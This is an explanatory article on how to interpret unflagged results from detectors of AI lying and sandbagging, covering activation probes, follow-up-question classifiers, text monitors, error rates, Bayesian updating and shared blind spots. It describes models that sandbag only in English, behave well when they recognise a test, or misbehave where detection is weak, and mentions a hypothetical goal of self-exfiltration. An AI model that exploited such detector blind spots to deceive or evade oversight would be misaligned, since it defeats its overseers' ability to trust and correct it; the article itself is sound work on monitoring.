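# Interpreting negative results from AI misbehaviour detectors under distribution shift

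## What the detectors are and what counts as a negative result

A detector of AI misbehaviour is a classifier that examines a language model's text, or the internal numbers the model computes while processing it, and flags signs of lying, deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging) or other unwanted conduct. The model being examined is called the subject model. A negative result is the absence of a flag. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) say that a working detector would reduce risk in safety evaluations, deployment and training. Their main worry is strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they argue that researchers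 do not yet have them. Existing detectors therefore rely on substitutes, such as models instructed to lie, which may differ from the inputs that matter most.

Suppose an auditor runs a lie detector over 1,000 transcripts from a model, each containing a question and the model's reply. The detector flags 1% of transcripts on ordinary harmless text, but it flags none of these 1,000. The set-up resembles the one in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), where a separate detector for each of four openly available models classifies every transcript as a lie or as honest, but the result of zero flags is invented.

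The model may have been honest throughout, it may have lied in a way the detector does not pick up, or the 1,000 questions may have given it no occasion to lie. To tell these apart, the auditor has to know how the detector produces a flag and what its published error rates measure.

### From input to flag

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each of its layers it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are its activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe the plainest version, the linear probe. (Their probes look for harmful requests from users, not for misbehaviour by the model, but the mechanism is the same.) The probe takes the activations at one layer near the middle of the model, multiplies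 each number by a learned weight and adds up the products, which gives one score per token. It then averages over the tokens and compares the average with a threshold. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, weights $w$ and threshold $\tau$:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j, \qquad \text{flag if } s > \tau$$

Real activations have thousands of components per token, but suppose there are only three, with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and a reply of four tokens. If the first token has activations (1.0, 0.5, 0.2), its score is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6. If the other three tokens score 0.0, 2.0 and 0.4, the average is 1.0, and a probe with a threshold of 0.8 flags the reply. If the reply continues for four more tokens that each score zero, the average drops to 0.5 and the probe no longer flags it, even though it still contains the lie. Some of the probes that Kramár and colleagues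 built avoid this by taking the highest weighted average over any window of ten tokens, so harmless tokens at the end don't lower the score.

A probe's weights come from labelled examples and reflect whatever separated those examples. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained one probe on short factual statements that came after instructions to be honest or deceptive, using only the last five tokens of each truncated statement. In use, the same probe averages over the whole visible reply. Training and use therefore differ even before anyone applies the probe to unusual inputs.

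A second design needs no activations. In *How to Catch an AI Liar*, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) ask the model a fixed list of yes/no questions after a reply that may be a lie. They reset the conversation after each question so that one answer cannot influence the next. The questions are unrelated to the suspected lie. Some are factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), some are about lying, and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. A logistic regression classifier then takes a weighted sum of the answers and converts it into a probability that the earlier reply was a lie.

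A finer version uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.2, the input for that question is ln 0.7 − ln 0.2, or about 1.25, which reflects small changes even when the answer stays the same. Cooney and colleagues use 50 such differences. The method assumes that a model which has just lied answers later questions differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a model can escape the classifier if it lied once and will not lie again, for instance because of an instruction to be truthful from then on.

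The two designs can be combined. For one of their probes, Cooney and colleagues ask the model a follow-up question, whether it lied in its last message. The probe examines the activations at the token where the model answers yes or no, so it can flag a lie even if the model denies lying.

A text monitor is another language model, prompted to judge the transcript. Cooney and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 Pro the subject model's reply and written reasoning, but removed the system prompt so that the monitor could not read the instruction to lie. The monitor rated its confidence that the reply was a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a flag. Other monitors return a verdict directly, with no adjustable threshold. Both kinds judge only the text, so their verdicts depend heavily on whether the transcript includes the reasoning and whether the reasoning reveals the lie.

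### Error rates and summary scores

Measuring a detector's errors requires cases whose true status is known. For example, a detector might flag 60 of the 100 lies in a test and 10 of the 1,000 honest replies.

| Measure | Definition | In this invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of misbehaving cases that the detector flags | 60% |
| Miss rate | Share of misbehaving cases that it does not flag | 40% |
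| False-alarm rate | Share of benign cases that it flags | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the detection rate and the share of benign cases left unflagged | (0.60 + 0.99) / 2 ≈ 0.80 |
| Negative likelihood ratio | Miss rate divided by 1 minus the false-alarm rate | 0.40 / 0.99 ≈ 0.40 |

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the medical names for these quantities. Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is 1 minus the false-alarm rate. The negative likelihood ratio is the factor by which a negative result multiplies the odds of misbehaviour.

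Balanced accuracy gives lies and honest replies equal weight, however many of each the test contains. A detector that never flags anything scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy is a poor guide to negative results, because detectors with the same score can miss very different shares of lies. A detector that scores 0.80 might miss 40% of lies and almost never flag an honest reply, or it might miss 20% of lies and flag 20% of honest replies.

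AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random misbehaving case scores above a random benign one, and 0.5 is again chance. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest replies score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A threshold of 0.6 catches one of the two lies. If 0.5 is subtracted from every score, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but the detector no longer flags anything. A high AUROC on new inputs therefore shows that a usable threshold may exist for them, but not that the threshold in use is close to it. Even when scores have not shifted, a detector with a high AUROC can miss most misbehaving cases at a low false-alarm rate. A probe for falsification in *AgentDecept* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.979 but catches 18.9%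 of the misbehaving cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

What counts as a "case" also varies. The 18.9% is a share of whole agent trajectories, while the 1% is a share of single neutral turns. If an agent takes 50 turns and false alarms occur independently, a 1% rate per turn gives about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm per trajectory. *Telling FIBS* (2026) also reports flags on single steps of an agent's work. Error rates per token, per step and per transcript are not interchangeable, so a reader has to check which one a paper reports.

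### Setting the threshold

A detector's threshold can be set using only benign text. For example, if the detector scores 1,000 harmless transcripts, a threshold just below the tenth-highest score flags ten of them, which is a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues set the thresholds for three of their four detectors this way, using Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and completions. The 1% rate can be expected only for text that resembles Alpaca, and because the method uses no examples of lying, it doesn't control the miss rate.

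A developer who has labelled attacks can trade missed attacks against false alarms when setting a threshold. Kramár and colleagues, whose detectors also look for harmful requests, chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. Any miss rate therefore depends partly on how many false alarms the developer was willing to tolerate. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their settings would need a different threshold from the rest, and that finding it requires labelled data. Auditors usually don't have labelled data for unfamiliar transcripts.

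Given how the threshold was set, zero flags is also an unlikely result for the invented audit. If all 1,000 transcripts were honest and scored like the calibration text, the detector would be expected to flag about ten of them by mistake. If the transcripts are independent of one another, the chance of no flags is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or roughly 1 in 23,000. So the lack of flags is mostly evidence that these transcripts score lower than the calibration text, and any lies among them may score lower too.

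### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which people trained or tested a detector and those on which they use it. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the general definition: write $X$ for the input and $Y$ for its true label, and a shift is any change in their joint probability distribution $P(X, Y)$. The miss rate depends on only one part of that distribution:

$$\text{miss rate} = P\big(s(X) \le \tau \mid Y = \text{misbehaving}\big)$$

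With the detector and its threshold fixed, the miss rate can change only if the misbehaving inputs change, so the test for each form of shift is whether it changes those inputs.

A probe trained on false answers to trivia may later be used on a model that is sandbagging, which is a different kind of misbehaviour. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains one way such a probe can fail. If it is fitted and tested only on contexts where the model is supposed to answer truthfully, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the test can't show whether the probe tracks truth or compliance. When a task prescribes a false answer, a probe that tracks compliance will score the lie as if it were a truthful answer.

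An altered input may contain the same misbehaviour in different words or at a different length, because someone has paraphrased, translated or padded the transcript. The eight-token reply above is a small example. Kramár and colleagues tested a much larger one. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on requests for help with cyberattacks placed inside prompts filled with entire code repositories.

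A different source means that the text comes from a person or from a model other than the one the detector was built for. A text monitor can still read it, but a probe needs activations, so someone has to run the text through a model that did not write it. *AgentDecept* gets its activations by running finished Gemini transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash. The activations of a model reading about a deception may not resemble those of a model committing one, and nobody can say how large the difference is when the source is unknown.

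A change in the share of misbehaving cases is the exception. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls this label shift: the proportion of each class changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. The detector that misses 40% of lies lets through about 40 when 1,000 transcripts contain 100 lies, and about 4 when they contain 10. The miss rate stays the same because $P(Y)$ does not appear in its formula, but the probability that an unflagged transcript is a lie changes.

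Medical sources disagree about whether a test's sensitivity stays the same when a disease becomes rarer. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats it as stable for practical purposes. Usher-Smith and colleagues object that the mix of cases tends to change along with their number. Their example is a pregnancy test, which would look more sensitive among women at an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, where more of the pregnancies are very early. Their argument is stronger, and it applies to AI detectors too. If half of a test set is blatant lies and the deployed model tells only a few subtle ones, the lies in deployment are both rarer and different in kind, and the difference in kind can raise the miss rate.

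### One transcript, a set of transcripts, a whole model

A negative result for a single transcript means that its score fell at or below the threshold. If the reply was a lie, the chance of a negative result is the detector's miss rate for that kind of lie.

A negative result for a set of transcripts is a claim about how many lies the set contains, and a mediocre detector can do rather well at supporting it. Suppose 5 of the 1,000 transcripts in the audit are lies and the detector has a 40% chance of missing each one. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. But five versions of the same lie may share a trait that the detector overlooks, and then the chance of missing all five is close to 40%. Such repetition is common in test data. For example, the dataset behind *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* has 6 to 12 transcripts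 for each statement.

A negative result about a whole model is a claim about what the model would do or what it believes, beyond the transcripts examined. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a claim that, with a probability of at least 95%, a model does not believe it has a certain goal. Such a claim needs a miss rate, an argument that the miss rate carries over to deployment, and inputs that would have elicited the misbehaviour. One of their model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a known misbehaviour) underperforms on maths questions in English but answers normally in any other language. An auditor who ran a perfect detector over 1,000 of its Spanish transcripts would get 1,000 correct negatives, but would be wrong to conclude that the model does not sandbag. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would mislead the auditor in the same way, and there would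 be no difference in language to reveal the problem.

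## How much a negative result should change one's estimate

A detector's error rates give the chance that it flags a transcript already known to contain misbehaviour or to be free of it. An auditor instead needs the chance that an unflagged transcript contains misbehaviour. Bayes' theorem gives this chance from the error rates and a prior, which is the probability of misbehaviour that the auditor would have assigned before running the detector.

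### Updating on one unflagged transcript

Write $M$ for misbehaviour and $N$ for no flag. After a negative result, the two possibilities have these probabilities:

$$P(M \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(N)}, \qquad P(\text{not } M \mid N) = \frac{P(N \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}{P(N)}$$

Dividing one equation by the other removes $P(N)$, the overall chance of no flag:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(M \mid N)}{P(\text{not } M \mid N)}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not } M)}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(N \mid M)}{P(N \mid \text{not } M)}}_{\text{negative likelihood ratio}}$$

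$P(N \mid M)$ is the miss rate and $P(N \mid \text{not } M)$ is 1 minus the false-alarm rate, so posterior odds equal prior odds times the negative likelihood ratio. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives an equivalent formula in probabilities. With prior $p$, miss rate $m$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the probability that an unflagged case is benign is

$$P(\text{not } M \mid N) = \frac{(1-f)(1-p)}{m\,p + (1-f)(1-p)}$$

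Suppose the prior probability that a transcript contains a lie is 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. If the detector misses 4% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies, a negative result multiplies those odds by 0.04/0.99, or about 0.040. The posterior odds are then about 0.0045, which is a probability of about 0.45%.

| Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Negative likelihood ratio | Probability of a lie, from a 10% prior | From a 50% prior |
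|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 0.040 | 0.45% | 3.9% |
| 26.8% | 1% | 0.27 | 2.9% | 21% |
| 99.13% | 0.5% | 0.996 | about 10% | about 50% |

The miss rates of 4% and 26.8% are for the same activation probe, before and after Cooney and colleagues corrected its threshold calibration. The drop in balanced accuracy looks moderate, from about 0.98 to 0.86, but an unflagged transcript becomes more than six times as likely to contain a lie. The 99.13% miss rate comes from Kramár and colleagues, whose detectors are designed to find harmful requests from users, not misbehaviour by the model. At that rate, a negative result barely changes the auditor's estimate.

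The false-alarm rate has little effect on these results while the miss rate is low. With a 4% miss rate, raising the share of honest replies flagged from 1% to 10% only raises the ratio from 0.040 to 0.044. The false-alarm rate starts to matter when the detection rate is close to it. If the detection rate is below the false-alarm rate, the ratio is above 1 and a negative result raises the odds of misbehaviour. For example, a detector that misses 99.13% of cases catches 0.87% of them. If it also flagged 1% of benign cases, its ratio would be 1.001, and a negative result would raise the odds very slightly.

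A negative result should raise one's estimate that a transcript contains a lie if the detector flags honest replies more often than lies. Suppose it flags 20% of lies and 40% of honest replies. It then leaves 80% of lies and 60% of honest replies unflagged, a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, so a negative result raises a 10% chance of a lie to about 13%. A probe that tracks compliance with the task could behave like this when the task prescribes a false answer. An auditor who knew about the reversal could swap the two verdicts, but otherwise would be reassured by the transcripts more likely to contain lies.

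The same rule gives the miss rate that a particular conclusion requires. Cooney and colleagues, for example, would like detectors to support the claim that a model is less than 5% likely to believe it has the goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Suppose the claim rested on one unflagged denial and the detector had a 1% false-alarm rate. A miss rate of 47% would be low enough with a 10% prior, but a 50% prior would require a miss rate of about 5%. Judging whether a detector is good enough for such a claim therefore requires stating a prior first.

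### Absence of evidence

People often respond to a clean result by saying that "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". Altman and Bland (1995) used that phrase as the title of a paper criticising a mistake in medicine, which is to treat a trial that found no statistically significant difference as proof that there is none. One of their examples was a trial that compared two treatments for bleeding veins in 100 patients, although a reported calculation had called for 1,800. If the treatments really differed by the amount that mattered to doctors, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result. The investigators still concluded that the two treatments were equally effective.

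At the usual significance level, the trial also has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no difference. Its negative likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the slogan holds without qualification. If the trial had been large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, the ratio would have been 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and the same non-significant result would have been fairly strong evidence against a difference that large.

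Taken literally, then, the slogan is false for any test that does better than chance. The prior is an average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by how often each result occurs:

$$P(M) = P(M \mid \text{flag})\,P(\text{flag}) + P(M \mid N)\,P(N)$$

If a flag would raise the probability of misbehaviour, the absence of a flag must lower it, because the probabilities after each result, weighted by how often that result occurs, average to the prior. But the two changes can differ greatly in size. For example, suppose a detector catches 20% of lies and never flags an honest reply, and the prior probability of a lie is 10%. The detector flags 2% of transcripts, and for those the probability of a lie rises to 100%. For the other 98%, it falls only to 8.2%.

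The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that nobody should take "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" literally, and that, read charitably, it means absence of evidence is typically not much evidence of absence. That is true of a detector that catches 20% of misbehaviour, but not of one that catches 96%. Another reading is that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence, because the size of the update depends on a likelihood that has no objective basis. This seems closer to the difficulty with AI detectors, where the calculation is sound but the miss rate used in it may be little more than a guess.

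Altman and Bland's second example shows how much information a yes-or-no result can discard. Only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant effect, yet an overview of all 24 found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Applying a threshold to detector scores can hide a signal in the same way. A thousand transcripts may all score below the threshold but noticeably higher than honest text, and an auditor who looks only at flags will miss the difference.

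### When the condition or the miss rate is uncertain

A detector rarely has one miss rate. It may catch nearly all lies in short English replies and very few in long agent transcripts, and the auditor may not know which kind of lie to expect. The miss rate to use is then an average over the possible conditions $c$:

$$P(N \mid M) = \sum_c P(c \mid M)\; m_c$$

Each weight $P(c \mid M)$ is the probability of condition $c$ given misbehaviour. If half of all misbehaviour occurs where the detector misses 4% of cases and half where it misses 95%, the average miss rate is 49.5%. With a 1% false-alarm rate throughout, the negative likelihood ratio is 0.5, so a 10% prior probability of misbehaviour falls to 5.3% for an unflagged transcript.

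The average miss rate should weight each condition by its share of the model's lies rather than its share of all transcripts, though the latter is easy to count. Suppose 95% of a model's transcripts are short chats, where the detector misses 4% of lies, and 5% are long agent runs, where it misses 95%. Weighting by transcripts gives an average miss rate of about 9%. But if the model tells 90% of its lies in the agent runs, the correct average is 86%. If a model can tell where detection is weak and chooses to misbehave there, nearly all of the weight belongs on the condition where the detector misses the most lies.

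An auditor who can observe the condition should use the estimate for that condition instead of the average. A negative result lowers the probability of misbehaviour from 10% to 0.45% for a short chat, but only to 9.6% for an agent run. The prior may also differ, since a 10% chance of misbehaviour overall need not mean 10% in each condition. The average of 5.3% is reasonable when the condition is unknown, but it describes neither kind of transcript. It also hides the fact that, with the half-and-half weights, 96% of the lies that get past the detector are in agent runs, where it misses 95% of lies.

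*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares deceptive responses that followed an injected instruction with spontaneous ones that did not. Its detectors separate instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00, but they do much worse on spontaneous deception. There, detectors trained on on-policy text score 0.61 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 on a 70-billion-parameter one, while those trained on off-policy text score 0.54 and 0.53. Any overall score for these detectors therefore depends on what share of the lies in the test set were instructed.

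Some of the spontaneous cases may also not be lies. In one, the supposedly deceptive response admits to a security breach in almost the same way as the truthful one, and their scores differ by no more than 0.01. Similar scores are reasonable for such similar responses, so the true gap between the conditions may be somewhat smaller than the measured one. AUROC is not a miss rate, so none of these numbers can be used directly in the formula.

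Often the auditor can't even list the conditions and knows only that the miss rate lies within some range. Each end of the range then gives its own posterior:

| What the auditor knows about the miss rate | Probability of a lie after a negative result |
|---|---|
| It is 4% | 0.45% |
| It is 95% | 9.6% |
| It is 4% for half of misbehaviour and 95% for the rest | 5.3% |
| It is between 4% and 95% | 0.45% to 9.6% |
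| It is at most 50% | 0% to 5.3% |
| Nothing | 0% to 10.1% |

These figures all use a 10% prior and a 1% false-alarm rate. Only the upper limit on the miss rate provides reassurance. If that limit is 100%, the range of estimates includes the prior and extends slightly past it. An auditor who wants a single number can use the average miss rate, which is all that matters for one transcript. But a reader who sees "5.3%" can't tell whether the detector misses half of all lies or has an unknown miss rate.

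Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, similarly ask medical researchers to recognise the full range of effects compatible with a non-significant result. They criticise the conclusion, drawn from one trial, that removing children's adenoids does not prevent further ear infections. The trial's 95% confidence interval included an 18-percentage-point reduction in risk.

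### From one transcript to a thousand

With a set of transcripts, the auditor's question is usually how *often* the model misbehaves. Let $r$ be the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour and $d$ the detection rate, and assume for the moment that the detector never raises a false alarm. Each transcript then has a chance $rd$ of a flag. If the transcripts are independent, the chance of no flags in $n$ of them is

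$$(1 - rd)^n \approx e^{-nrd}$$

The 95% upper bound on $r$ is the highest rate at which zero flags would still have a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-nrd}$ equal to 0.05 gives $nrd = -\ln 0.05$, which is almost exactly 3, so

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

With a perfect detector ($d = 1$), this is the "rule of three" that medical statisticians use. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction, the rate of bad reactions is probably below 3 in 1,500. An imperfect detector reduces the effective sample size, so 1,000 transcripts with a detection rate of 20% give the same bound as 200 transcripts with a perfect detector.

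| Detection rate | Upper bound on the misbehaviour rate after no flags in 1,000 transcripts |
|---|---|
| 96% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 30% |

Weak detectors are more useful on sets of transcripts than on single ones. If a detector catches 20% of lies, a negative result on one transcript barely changes the estimate, but negative results on all of 1,000 transcripts rule out all but fairly low rates of lying, provided that the 20% rate holds for these transcripts and the misses are independent.

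The bound also gives the number of transcripts needed to support a planned claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this number for tests that send adversarial prompts to a model and count the harmful outputs. To rule out a harm rate of 1% with at most a 5% chance of error, a tester needs 299 prompts with no harmful output. Kaur's figure applies only if the tester recognises every harmful output. If a detector catches only 20% of them, the number rises to about 1,500.

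When misbehaviour is rare, an informative test can require more prompts than a tester can realistically run. Kaur considers a tester who wants a clean result to halve the odds that the harm rate is $p$ rather than $p/2$. With at most 100,000 prompts, this is possible only if $p$ is above roughly 1 in 72,000. Below that rate, only a more sensitive scoring rule can help.

Kaur's general formula allows for false alarms too. If $q_1$ is the chance of a flag per trial from an unsafe model and $q_0$ the chance from a safe one, a clean result over $n$ trials has the likelihood ratio

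$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

When $q_1$ equals $q_0$, the ratio is 1 for any $n$. One clean trial of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones provides more evidence than five clean trials of a procedure that flags 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones.

Applying the formula to lie detection shows how much the bounds in the table depend on there being no false alarms. This example compares a model that lies in 1% of transcripts with one that never lies, using a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate. After 1,000 transcripts with no flags, the ratio is about 1 in 15,000 if the detection rate is 96%, and about 0.15 if it is 20%. If the detection rate is 1%, the ratio is exactly 1, because the detector flags lies and honest replies equally often. The bound of 30% then no longer holds, and the result is compatible with a model that lies every time.

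These calculations also need $n$ to be fixed in advance. An auditor has not fixed $n$ if they read transcripts until the bound looks good enough and would have carried on after a flag. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) construct a bound that holds at every step simultaneously, so a developer can check it repeatedly and stop whenever it falls below a chosen level. Their bound limits the probability that the next output contains a *kind* of failure that testing has not yet found, whereas the rule of three limits how common misbehaviour is. A developer who has already fixed the known failures may care more about new kinds of failure.

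### Correcting the flag rate for the detector's errors

When a detector does flag something, the share of flagged transcripts is still not the share that misbehave. The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the statisticians who published it in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives it in two steps. Flags come either from misbehaving transcripts at the detection rate $d$ or from benign ones at the false-alarm rate $f$, so the expected share of flags is

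$$a = d\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

and solving for $r$ gives

$$\hat r = \frac{a - f}{d - f}$$

If a detector with a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1% flags 3% of transcripts, the estimated rate of misbehaviour is 0.02/0.59, or 3.4%. If the detection rate is 20% instead, the estimate is 0.02/0.19, or 10.5%.

The denominator, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, measures how well the detector tells the two classes apart. The correction fails when the denominator is zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that it is fragile when the denominator is small. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, one extra percentage point of flags raises the estimate by 1.7 points if the detection rate is 60%, and by 50 points if it is 3%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explicitly assumes that the detection rate is above the false-alarm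 rate. If it is lower, the denominator is negative, and more flags reduce the estimate.

If a detector raises no flags and its false-alarm rate is also zero, the estimate is $0/d$, which is zero whether the detector catches 96% of lies or 1%. If the false-alarm rate is instead 1% and the detection rate is 60%, the estimate is −1.7%, an impossible value that analysts would normally round up to zero. Neither point estimate shows how much misbehaviour could have gone undetected, so the auditor needs the upper bound.

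*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a language model judge that checks agents handling customer transactions for defects. The judge catches only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and in one case it flagged nothing. The paper concludes that a near-zero flag rate is uninformative about the true defect rate, and that any higher flag rate from such a judge is a large undercount. Both conclusions are too strong as general rules. A 20% detection rate per conversation turn would give a useful bound on the true defect rate after enough turns. But the paper acknowledges that its 20% is a share of defect patterns, and the bound can't be calculated without a rate per turn.

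The claim about undercounting leaves out false alarms. If a judge catches 20% of defective turns and flags 5% of clean ones, a reported rate of 5.5% corresponds to a true rate of about 3.3%, so the reported rate is too high. The paper's example, in which a reported rate of 10% implies that 29–56% of all turns are defective, uses a false-alarm rate of zero.

$d$ and $f$ come from a calibration set of labelled examples, so they have sampling error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes confidence intervals for this setting and a way of allocating the labelled examples that makes the intervals shorter. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, the interval that Rogan and Gladen originally suggested performs poorly, and several popular alternatives treat the error rates as known exactly.

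None of these intervals accounts for the possibility that the calibration set was the wrong kind of data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the paper used those rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human. The paper calls it "a plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates carry over to such pairs. Resampling the calibration pairs widens the interval to account for chance variation among them, but not for a shift from one kind of pair to another.

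### Too few false alarms

Zero flags was already surprising in the invented audit, because a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate has only about a 4 in 100,000 chance of flagging none of 1,000 benign transcripts. The chance of no flags falls below 5% after 299 benign transcripts, so an auditor can become suspicious well before reaching 1,000. These figures are correct only if false alarms are independent. If the 1,000 transcripts came from only ten templates, and each template either always triggered the detector or never did, the chance of no flags would be about 90%, so zero flags would not be surprising.

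With independent transcripts, though, even an unlikely fault becomes the most likely explanation for a lack of flags. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault in the set-up, such as a threshold on the wrong scale or activations from the wrong layer, stops the detector from flagging anything. The detector is certain to flag none of 1,000 transcripts if the fault exists, but has a 4 in 100,000 chance of flagging none if there is no fault and the model is honest. If the auditor took the model to be honest, the probability of a fault after 1,000 unflagged transcripts is about 96%.

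*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in general. One of its examples is a police line-up in which each witness picks a guilty suspect about half the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. There is also a small chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not he is guilty. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can bring the probability of guilt to 95%.

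Evidence from unflagged transcripts can follow the same pattern. For example, a detector might have a detection rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, with a prior of 10% that the model lies in 1% of its transcripts and 90% that it never lies. The table gives the probability that the model is one that lies, given $n$ transcripts and no flags, first assuming that the detector works and then allowing a 1-in-1,000 chance of the fault.

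| Transcripts, all unflagged | Detector certain to work | 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 400 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 9.6% |

If the detector flags nothing in 400 transcripts, the auditor has good reason to feel reassured, but almost all of that reassurance is gone if it has still flagged nothing after 1,000. By then a broken detector explains the result far better than an honest model does, so a few false alarms would have been more reassuring than no flags at all.

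Even without a bug, the transcripts may score lower than the text used to set the threshold, for instance because they are longer. In that case the false-alarm rate really is near zero, but the published detection rate no longer applies, because it was measured at a threshold that flags 1% of benign text. An auditor who sees no flags and applies the rule of three, assuming no false alarms and taking the 96% detection rate from the paper, is therefore combining two numbers that may not hold for the same inputs.

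### Blind spots that all transcripts share

The bounds for sets of transcripts also treat each miss as a separate piece of bad luck. Return to the detector that misses 4% of lies in one condition and 95% in the other, with equal chances of each. Suppose that a model either lies in every transcript or never lies, and that ten of its transcripts are unflagged. If the condition varied independently between transcripts, the likelihood ratio would be $0.5^{10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. But if all the lies come from the same model with the same habit, the condition is probably the same for all ten. The ratio is then

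$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.04^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.95^{10}}{0.99^{10}} \approx 0.33$$

The ratio falls only from 0.5 to 0.33 after nine more transcripts. For a single transcript it depended only on the average miss rate, but for many transcripts it depends on the chance that the miss rate is very high.

The extreme case gives a simple limit. Let $u$ be the probability that the detector cannot pick up this kind of misbehaviour at all, so that it flags the lies no more often than honest text. With probability $1-u$ it works normally, and each transcript from the misbehaving model has a chance $q$ of a flag. Then

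$$P(\text{no flags} \mid \text{misbehaving model}) = u\,(1-f)^n + (1-u)(1-q)^n \;\ge\; u\,(1-f)^n$$

The factor $(1-f)^n$ is the chance of no false alarms, which is also the chance that the detector flags nothing from an honest model. Dividing by it gives a likelihood ratio that can never fall below $u$, however many transcripts the auditor reads.

These figures use the same detector and 10% prior as the table above and leave out the chance of a fault. If $u$ is 5%, the probability that the model lies is 0.58% after 1,000 unflagged transcripts and 0.55% after 10,000, and further unflagged transcripts don't noticeably lower it. The lowest reachable probability is 2.2% if $u$ is 20% and 5.3% if $u$ is 50%.

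Gunn and colleagues found the same limit in cryptography, where programs need large prime numbers. Each round of a standard test has at least a 75% chance of detecting that a composite number is not prime. A composite number therefore passes $k$ rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$, and 64 rounds bring this down to the usual target of $2^{-128}$. But a stray memory error could alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues put the probability of such an error at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ after a month in memory, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the target. Additional rounds do not reduce this probability, because the error would affect every round, but error-correcting memory does.

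Nobody has a comparable estimate of $u$ for AI misbehaviour, and there are reasons to think it is not tiny. One reason, which Kaur describes, is that a model may be able to tell when it is being tested and adopt a single strategy for the whole evaluation. Every observation then depends on that strategy, so the total evidence is limited by how much the strategy reveals, no matter how many prompts the tester sends. Using several detectors lowers $u$ only to the extent that their blind spots differ.

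Li and colleagues designed their procedure to address shared blindness. A cheap automated judge does much of the labelling, but every failure must have some chance of an audit that establishes the true label. Without these audits, the procedure would never detect the failures that the judge always misses. Audits are possible when a failure leaves a trace that a person can verify, such as a deleted database, but they are much harder to arrange for lies about a model's own goals.

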